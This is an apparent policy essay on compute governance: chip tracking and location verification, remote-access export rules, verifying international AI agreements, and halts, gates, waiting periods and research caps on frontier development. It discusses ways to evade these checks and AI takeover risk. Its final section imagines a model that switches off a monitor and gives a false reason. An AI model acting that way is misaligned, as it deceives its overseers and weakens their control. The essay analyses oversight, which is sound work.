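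A licence controls the sale of a chip but not what happens to it afterwards. "We have no idea where they go," Dorsey (2026) complained in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips into China, but said Nvidia had obeyed the law (Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China (AIAIAI.FYI (2026), in *SemiAnalysis*). At 1.4 kilowatts each, that would be about a million chips, enough for 33 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ operations each. Smuggling would still be a serious gap even if this estimate were far too high.

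Location verification is meant to check where an exported chip is. The chip contains a secret key. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key and returns it, and the server measures the round-trip time. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip with a round trip of 4 milliseconds is at most 400 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer. If an exporter sells a chip to a Malaysian data centre near Singapore and a server in Singapore gets a reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is not in China, because a reply even from Hainan, China's southern island province, would take at least 20 milliseconds.

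This method reveals a chip's approximate location but not what it is computing. The Center for AI Safety, which supports making the method compulsory, argues that it would also let the government approve more exports, because officials could see which chips were not where they should be. Engineers have demonstrated it on H100s, according to Dorsey. But a demonstration with a cooperative owner doesn't show that the key would stay secret from a smuggler who has the chip and plenty of time. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip, so the system has to treat a missing response as a warning, even though broken and stored chips don't respond either.

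The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require a mechanism of this kind on exported chips. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would allow location signals, periodic inspections, certificates from American companies that control the chips, or other methods the commerce secretary chooses. A House committee approved a later version in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026).

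Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an owner who knew the date could move the evidence first. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound. The Act's March text also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, which would not cover smuggled chips already in China.

The industry's main objection is feasibility. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do the tracking (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed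 his account.

*New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported on 9 December that the House had included the Chip Security Act in its final version of the annual defence bill, along with two other bills. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would restrict equipment for making chips. All three will probably become law, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). A separate bill to reward people who report illegal exports passed the Senate in May (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). Informants may do more against smuggling than any signal from a chip, since they can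 also report chips that have stopped sending one.

### Who rents them

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could legally rent one abroad. The Commerce Department decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export (Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026)). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, narrows this exception. An exporter now needs a licence to supply chips to an overseas data centre if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027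 to get a licence or stop.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Over 90 days, that many chips could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ useful operations, a quarter of the European Union's compute threshold and a fortieth of California's. The threshold is therefore low enough to stop a Chinese developer from training a frontier model in one rented data centre. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing its chips among networked buildings.

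Exporters and data centres have to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. In some cases they also have to know what a customer is doing, because the rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. A social media company that also trains language models could rent chips for recommendations and use them for training instead. The provider would have to inspect the customer's work to notice, and most customers expect cloud companies not to do this.

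The rule has already been expensive. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since it took effect. It also expects Chinese developers to move training to China while running finished models overseas. American officials would then see less of the training than they did when it took place in Malaysia.

Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries (IANS (2026), in *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act*). Like the November rule, it sorts customers by nationality and isn't mainly about dangerous models. An American start-up that rents 32,000 chips and takes no precautions would therefore attract no attention under either.

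### What a data centre contains and what it is doing

President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, required companies to report very large computing clusters as well as training runs. The threshold for a cluster was a maximum speed of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100 chips. A company could have trained a model with 10²⁶ operations in 90 days on a cluster a third that size without having to report the cluster, so the order relied on developers to report such runs. The European Union requires developers to report models but not computing clusters.

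The United States has also used access to chips to reward openness. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) made it easier for foreign data centres to receive chips if officials had vetted them first. Belfield would extend this idea to developers everywhere, allowing a company to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if it accepts oversight. The largest data centres would send auditors anonymised reports on how they used their chips, and inspectors might eventually visit.

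None of this shows what a chip has been computing. Belfield describes an idea from a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. An idle chip can solve the puzzle in time, but a supposedly idle chip busy with an undeclared training run may not. Because the auditor learns only whether the chip was busy, the method protects trade secrets well, but it works poorly in a data centre where most chips are legitimately busy.

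Shavit's own scheme goes further by having each chip occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, while the developer keeps records of its training. An inspector picks some fingerprints, asks the developer to show which training run they came from, and repeats a small part of that run to see whether the results match. This requires access to the weights and the training data, which are the developer's most valuable secrets. Developers would probably accept this only if the check took place on sealed machines that gave the inspector only the result.

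Inspectors would need to check relatively few chips to detect a hidden run. A run using 32,000 chips would occupy about 5% of a data centre the size of Colossus 2 if it held only H100s. An inspector who checked 62 chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one from the run. In a country with 10 million H100s, the inspector would need to check about 930. But these figures assume that every check works and that the list of chips is complete. Even checking every registered chip would not uncover a run on smuggled ones, so verification depends on tracking chips.

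### Objections to relying on compute

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. At the sixfold annual gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated, a model that takes 32,000 chips today would take about 5,400 in a year and fewer than 760, the threshold of the November rule, in a little over two years. Supporters of monitoring can reply that the companies with the most chips benefit from the same algorithms, so the first model with a new dangerous ability will probably still come from a large cluster. This is a good reason to monitor, but monitoring then gives the public time to prepare, not lasting control.

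A developer can also divide a run among many sites. Forty-two centres with 760 chips each could perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, and each would draw only about a megawatt, roughly as much as a large office building. Belfield concedes that advances in this kind of training would make the case for compute governance much weaker. They would most undermine the declaration of large data centres, since none of the 42 would be large. Chip tracking would be less affected, because the developer would still have to buy or rent 32,000 chips. Exchanging updates between distant sites slows training, but how much depends on methods that are still improving.

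The objection that seems hardest to answer is that, to an outsider, reinforcement learning looks much like serving customers, because both involve running a model to produce answers. Companies spend a growing share of their computing power on these two activities. If the owner of Colossus 2 used 90% of it to serve customers, the remaining 95 megawatts would still be enough for two runs of 10²⁶ operations every 90 days. The difficulty of telling the two activities apart would also make it hard to enforce a cap on the computing power a company spends on research.

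Inspectors could limit how much data flows between the chips that serve customers. Pretraining requires chips to exchange enormous updates constantly, while answering a question produces only a little text, so the limit would expose a hidden pretraining run. It would work less well against reinforcement learning, where groups of chips can produce answers separately for longer before they need new weights.

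Most of this monitoring misses open-weight models, since someone who downloads one doesn't need to train it. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at one byte each, fits in the memory of a single server with eight H100s. Customer checks and data-centre declarations would not reveal one server. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can recall the model once it is released. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right points. The obvious point is the training run, because a government that knew about it could at least ask for tests before the developer published the weights. After publication, monitoring compute would do very little.

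### Checking an agreement between countries

Two governments that agreed to limit frontier training would each want proof that the other was complying. Belfield proposes an international AI agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to certify that each country regulates frontier AI properly. Countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. The agreement would start with a unique ID number for every chip and a shared registry, then add random audits and records of each change of owner. Only later would it rely on security features inside the chips. Belfield expects this to take years or decades.

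The threat of losing imports would work on countries with no chip industry. It would work less well on China, which makes its own, though worse, AI chips, and hardly at all on the United States, which controls much of the supply and is home to most of the leading developers. For those two, the motive to comply would have to be fear of what the other would do without an agreement. Past AI training is also harder for inspectors to detect than uranium enrichment. Enrichment leaves particles that an inspector can collect with a cloth months later, whereas a finished training run leaves no trace on a chip unless someone arranged to record it.

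In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. These rely on security features in the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, or people, such as protected whistleblowers. A government that defeated one method might still be caught by another. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that some of the technology has yet to be built or stress-tested.

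Timing a signal from an H100 is the most advanced part of compute monitoring, and it only establishes where the chip is. Nobody has shown in public that secrets stored on a chip are safe from a government that owns the chip and has a good laboratory, or that inspectors can tell training from ordinary use across a full-sized data centre without seeing the developer's weights. Inspectors would also need a complete count of the advanced chips already in use to draw a fair sample, and no such count exists. The registry needs the least new technology, and each year without it adds to the number of chips that nobody can trace.

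## Whether precaution should block, condition or slow development

Even if two governments could count each other's chips, they would still have to agree on what to limit. Cautious governments and developers have four main options, which they can combine.

A halt stops everyone from training more capable models until someone shows that it is safe to continue. A gate lets development continue but requires the developer to pass a check before each step, such as a large training run or a release. The check can be a capability threshold or a safety case, which is an argument that the model is safe enough for a stated use. A limit on pace restricts how fast models improve, even if they pass every test. The resilience approach does not restrict development and instead strengthens society's defences, for example by repairing software and screening DNA orders.

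Suppose that in March a developer finishes a model that passes all its tests and is very good at AI research. A halt would have stopped the developer from training it. A gate would let the developer sell the model and start using it for research immediately. A 60-day waiting period, one kind of limit on pace, would let the developer sell the model in March but not use it to build a successor until May. A government that relied on resilience would not interfere.

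People use the word "pacing" loosely. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) applies it to gates, limits on inputs such as computing power, and direct limits on speed. He separates pacing from safety law, since someone could oppose every safety standard and still want slower progress to give defenders time to react.

### From the 2023 letter to the proposals of 2026

In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading companies stopped. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then, because nobody could say what to do with the time. The models of 2023 could hardly deceive anyone or act as agents, so he compares studying their alignment to doing human psychology on bacteria.

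The idea of slowing development came up again in the summer of 2026, when more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research. *Should we pace AI self-improvement* finds three premises in the letter: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be dangerous, and having the option to slow down is a good response. A government could accept all three without slowing research yet, since the third concerns only the option to do so.

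In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040. Superintelligence means AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task. The group's Plan A relies on an international agreement to slow development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, proposes an international ban until scientists know how to build powerful AI safely.

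Anthropic also raised the possibility of a pause that summer, provided that well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped together and could verify one another's compliance. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai concludes that both the United States and China would have to take part, and describes the proposal as part of Anthropic's long effort to build a reputation for safety. Some American researchers were suspicious too. Scientific American noted that the call came days after the company had confidentially filed to go public, and quoted Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, as saying that the big companies were joining a "hype train". A warning can be true even if it benefits the company that issues it, so the suspicion is a reason to look for outside evidence, such as METR's.

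### Four premises of a halt

The case for a halt begins with the claim that the harm may be irreversible. If a misaligned model gained lasting control of the computers it ran on, developers could not replace it with a repaired version. Amodei accepts that the danger is serious but rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. If so, the possibility of irreversible harm calls for care but not necessarily for a halt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei gives no argument that the risks can be made so small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align a superintelligent system, and thinks that making the risks very small would require many years of slower development.

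The case for a halt also depends on tests being unable to rule out the harm. The evidence for this is good, at least for misaligned models. METR's reviewers could not confidently rule out misalignment from Anthropic's report, and Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. But if no evidence could show that a model is safe, a halt that required such evidence would never end, so its supporters have to say which discovery would lift it. Westover favours an international ban until there is a science of how to build powerful AI safely, which is a reasonable goal but has no date.

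The third premise is that people would use the time well. Amodei now believes they would, because current models give researchers a lot to study, and he thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which supports slowing development, argues that extra time would be more useful later, when better models can help with safety research, and that the early stages are also less dangerous. A halt today might use up political support and America's lead when both are least useful.

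The main reply, from the same post, is that a government that plans to stop later may change its mind, or may recognise the dangerous stage only after models have passed it. Some of the group's members clearly favour aggressive slowing today, while others see little or no benefit in it. They all agree that it should start at about the point when companies would rather dismiss all their human programmers than give up AI. Their median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030.

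Finally, a halt works only if it also binds competitors. An observer quoted in Scientific American doubted that even Elon Musk would slow down, let alone China. The US government can make Musk slow down, but not China. The AI Futures Project thinks that Washington could order a pause with almost no preparation, for instance by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. A reader commenting on an AI Futures Project post objects that no existing statute clearly allows this. Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to make factories produce more, and an ordinary rule takes 12 to 24 months of drafts and public comments, after which a single judge can suspend it. This is a strong argument against relying on existing laws to order a pause, though Congress could pass a new one.

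An agreement with China is harder. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats the feasibility of international restraint as one of the hardest questions, but says the narrow chip supply chain gives governments some leverage. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, without waiting for an agreement, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as the competition allows. His plan depends on the American government recognising in time that talks have failed and being willing to restart.

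### What Amodei and OpenAI propose

Amodei calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But in September he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was his fear that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could hijack computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

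His November essay outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a gate. The gate would let the government block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. The government could stop internal use as well as public release, but only through a defined administrative process. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that in most cases states could set stricter rules than the federal law. Companies that complied with the law would still be liable for harm caused by carelessness.

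For the speed limit, Amodei favours a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a developer may not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. An agency could lengthen the period. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, thinks that even this would limit the "recursive" part of recursive self-improvement, because a developer could no longer use a new model to work on its successor as soon as the new model was ready.

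Anthropic is also postponing its next pretraining run. Amodei will extend the delay beyond January if he is not satisfied with progress on safety by then, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news may have contributed, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a serious loss.

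Amodei hopes competitors will copy such measures in what he calls a Race to the Top. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, so it also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. He thinks even Anthropic's own standards are far too low to justify that.

On the same day, OpenAI published a different proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could change as safety methods improve. Reece describes the difference as one between how fast AI improves and how much smarter than people it gets. A limit on speed alone would eventually allow any level of ability, whereas a limit on capability would apply however slowly a company approached it. But there is no agreed way to measure a model's ability "relative to people", and The Information's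 *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will soon find it hard to get all the frontier developers to agree on a method.

### How much delay each measure buys

The AI Futures Project has a computer model of how AI research speeds up as machines take over more of it. Lifland used the model to estimate the effect of Amodei's measures. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a rougher estimate of the effect of capping the share of computing power that a company may spend on improving capabilities.

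| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
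| Cap of 15% on capabilities research, from January 2027 | Runaway acceleration of AI research | About a year |

Lifland's figures are medians from wide ranges, so the delay is longer in half of the simulations. For the longer waiting period, he assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. He calls this generous, and Amodei's version would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities. For the 14-day figures, he assumes the company keeps to the rule throughout the period of rapid automation, although Anthropic has adopted it only as an experiment. Some of the model's settings are personal judgements by members of a group that wants slower development.

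The delays from waiting periods add up. As a simplified example, suppose that each new model doubles the speed of research. During a two-month wait, the developer works at half the speed it otherwise could, so it loses a month, or three months over three generations of models. If each new model speeds up research by only 10%, each wait sets the developer back by less than a week. The rule therefore causes little delay if sceptics are right that AI will not speed up its own development much, and causes the most delay when progress is fastest.

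The six-week training delay gains so little time because Anthropic's staff can keep running experiments and looking for better algorithms, and the January run can use whatever they find. Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the gain. Even if it were a week, the delay would be valuable mainly for the security work Anthropic does in the meantime.

Other assumptions give different results. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that better algorithms come from experiments, which need computing power. Under that assumption, halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth of a model's time horizon. A horizon that doubles every six months would take about ten months to rise from 12 hours to 40, but about 21 months if computing power grew half as fast. This calculation excludes the possibility that AI rapidly improves its own software without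 more chips, a possibility that worries many supporters of slowing down.

### Research caps or safety cases

A cap on research requires the public to know how companies use their chips. Larsen and Dean propose that each company log every job, sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities, and publish the totals after an independent auditor has checked them. In their example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research, 19% on customers and 4% on other research, including safety. A 15% cap would cut its capabilities research by about three-quarters. Larsen and Dean expect the year gained by the cap would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to set up a more lasting agreement.

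The AI Futures Project suggests minimums instead, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research. An auditor may be unable to tell safety research from capabilities research, because many projects help with both. The group would therefore make companies publish the code and results of the safety share. A company that hid capabilities research there would pay for all of it but share the benefit with its rivals. But companies may then avoid using their best code in safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful.

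Leicht thinks limits on inputs are fairly easy to game. For example, a developer could sell its model's services to a friendly company, which would use them to produce training data and send the data back. The computing power used would count as computing power for serving a customer. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' data.

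Requiring a safety case addresses risk more directly than a cap does, because a company's speed doesn't determine how careful it is. It also rewards safer designs. A company that chose a less efficient model whose reasoning people could read would have an easier case to make, whereas under a cap it would fall behind. Amodei's gate follows this approach.

Westover objects that requiring an approved safety case comes too late. He compares relying on this requirement to braking only near the edge of a cliff and finding that the brakes are weaker than expected. Thieves may also steal an algorithm before the developer has built anything that needs a safety case. And since nobody knows what a good safety case for a dangerous model looks like, companies under commercial pressure will probably get weak ones approved. As a stopgap, he would rather bar companies from using any model less than six months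 old for AI research, or cap the computing power they use for that research.

In an earlier post, the AI Futures Project was more favourable to risk assessments and considered them the best system if the assessors were competent. For illustration, it supposed that development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and that assessments could reduce this to 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three companies, that would mean allowing each about a 1% risk a month, which would reach a combined 40% after 17 months. The probabilities are invented, but they show that a monthly limit that sounds strict can allow a large total risk across several companies and many months.

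A gate makes sense for risks that testers can measure, such as whether a filter stops most requests for help with a virus. Testers cannot yet measure whether a model is hiding its aims, so a cap, which does not depend on that measurement, suits that risk better. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, combines the two ideas. It would first specify thresholds for the kinds of automated research that are likely to be dangerous. A company that crossed one would have to shift resources from that research to serving users, making models safer, or strengthening society's defences. This delays restrictions until there is some evidence of danger, but it relies on somebody noticing in time that a company has crossed a threshold.

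### Stronger defences instead of gates

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will end in superintelligence, partly because they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks.

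Resilience has a major practical advantage over any restriction on American developers because it works whoever built the model. A hospital with updated software is safer from attacks that use an American model, a Chinese model or one downloaded last year.

But defenders are organisations too, and if organisations change slowly, many hospitals will still be installing last year's updates when the next model arrives, while a small criminal group can switch tools in an afternoon. Leicht makes a similar point about defenders who have barely dealt with Claude Mythos when an open-weight equivalent appears. Resilience also does little about a misaligned model inside a developer's own network. The approach is therefore more convincing alongside some limit on pace than as a replacement for one.

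Some opponents of a pause want development to go ahead even at considerable risk. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that recent progress depends on an exceptional wave of investment. A pause would frighten investors and leave only gradual chip improvements to drive progress, so humanity might never build superintelligence, which wolajacy considers worse than a moderate risk of extinction. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this fear hard to understand. She compares it to a person on fire refusing to be put out in case they can never get warm again, and argues that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is so valuable.

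wolajacy's argument is better at showing that a pause could be long than that it would be permanent, since chips would keep improving. It also applies mainly to a full stop. Under a waiting period or a research cap, companies could continue to sell their models, and investors would continue to earn something from them.

### China, lost benefits and other recurring arguments

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) argued that democracies must stay ahead because authoritarian governments could use AI to repress citizens on a new scale and to shift the balance of power. If so, how long the United States can delay development depends on the size of its lead. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. The AI Futures Project puts the lead at 4 to 8 months but thinks that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese developers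 learn so much from American models and algorithms. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) estimated that America had ten times China's computing power, worth a lead of one or two years.

A waiting period that delays development by two months would use up only part of the lead under any of these estimates. A cap that delays it by a year would use up most or all of the lead, and a halt of many years by the United States alone would exceed it. Competition with China is therefore a strong argument against a long unilateral halt but a weak one against the waiting period. The argument also depends on American companies being able to protect their models from theft. If China can steal the best models, faster development gives it better models to steal, so a few months spent on security might increase the lead.

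Delay also costs lives. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei thinks that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Suppose that such cures would save 10 million people a year. A two-month delay would then cost about 1.7 million lives and a ten-year halt 100 million. To save as many lives as it costs, each would have to reduce the probability of a catastrophe by at least this much:

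| Deaths in the catastrophe | Two-month delay | Ten-year halt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 17 percentage points | Impossible |
| 8 billion (everyone) | 0.02 percentage points | 1.25 percentage points |

The figures leave out future generations, which would strengthen the case for caution, and any benefits AI might bring outside medicine, which would weaken it. They also count every cure as delayed, although under a research cap doctors and biologists could still use existing models and might even get more computing power. Still, the table shows why people who think extinction unlikely and people who fear it reach such different conclusions about a long halt. On these assumptions, concern about a severe pandemic alone could not justify a long halt.

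Critics also worry that slowing development would protect the largest companies. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would let frontier developers work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which a start-up might read as confirming that worry. Whether a slowdown protects the largest companies depends partly on how the rule is designed. Suppose one company has a million chips and another has 100,000. If each may use only 15% of its chips for research, they have 150,000 and 15,000 research chips, so the smaller company stays ten times behind and can no longer catch up by putting all its chips into research. A ceiling of 50,000 research chips per company would let the smaller company match the larger one. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a fixed ceiling with a progressive tax below it, and the tax would fall mostly on the largest spenders.

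Any of these rules also gives the state more power. The AI Futures Project considers safety cases the easiest to abuse, because an assessor who favours one company can always call the decision a matter of judgement. A numerical cap applies to every company, and a clear breach is harder to excuse. Leicht adds that doing nothing may also lead to state intervention, because if a crisis comes before anyone has prepared a moderate rule, politicians may shut down a laboratory or take control of the industry.

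The last common objection is that limits on training would let unused computing power build up, causing a sudden jump when the limits ended. If a government froze the size of training runs for three years while the number of available chips doubled every year, a developer could start a run eight times larger when the freeze ended. Companies could also spend the freeze preparing data. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* explains that progress would speed up only if the policy ended suddenly or companies evaded it, and if they could then largely catch up to where they would have been without it. A government that doubled the permitted size each year would avoid the jump. The risk is greater with an international agreement because it might last for years and then collapse within a week.

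### One unexplained incident

Suppose a new model passes every test of its abilities and its safeguards, but during routine programming work inside the company, it once switched off a monitor and gave a false reason for doing so. Nobody was harmed. The engineers have complete records but cannot explain why the model did it or make it happen again.

The clean tests are much less reassuring than they look. If the model does this once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has a 99% chance of missing it. Testers would need about three million tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it again. A company that gives the model ten million tasks a week should expect about ten repeats, some of which may occur where the monitor matters more.

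A gate based only on dangerous capabilities would let the model through, because the incident is not evidence about whether the model can build a weapon. A gate that requires a safety case should stop it, at least for some uses, since the developer can no longer claim that the model doesn't tamper with its monitors. Westover worries that the developer would point to its 10,000 clean tests and a tired assessor would accept them.

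A 14-day waiting period would keep the model away from its successor, but it would end whether or not anyone had found the cause of the problem. OpenAI took months to discover some of its incidents, so two weeks is unlikely to be enough. A research cap would affect this model no more than any other. Stronger defences in society would help only if the problem spread outside the company.

An unexplained event at one company may be a reason to halt the whole industry, because companies use similar training methods and may share the flaw that caused it. But if one such event could stop every company, employees would be under great pressure not to report it. Competitors would also have no way to end the halt, since only the company where the event occurred has the model and records needed to explain it.

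A narrower restriction fits the evidence better. The developer could keep selling access to the model under closer monitoring, because it can still withdraw a hosted model. It should not let the model train its successor, change the monitors or handle the weights, because a repeat of the behaviour during those tasks could do lasting damage. The restriction would end when engineers could reproduce the behaviour and show that a repair had removed it. If they could not do so within a fixed time, the developer would go back to an earlier version and train it differently.

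A company whose new model had doubled its research speed would lose half of that speed for as long as the restriction lasted, so its managers would have a strong incentive to accept the first plausible explanation of the incident. Someone other than the developer should therefore decide when the incident has been explained.
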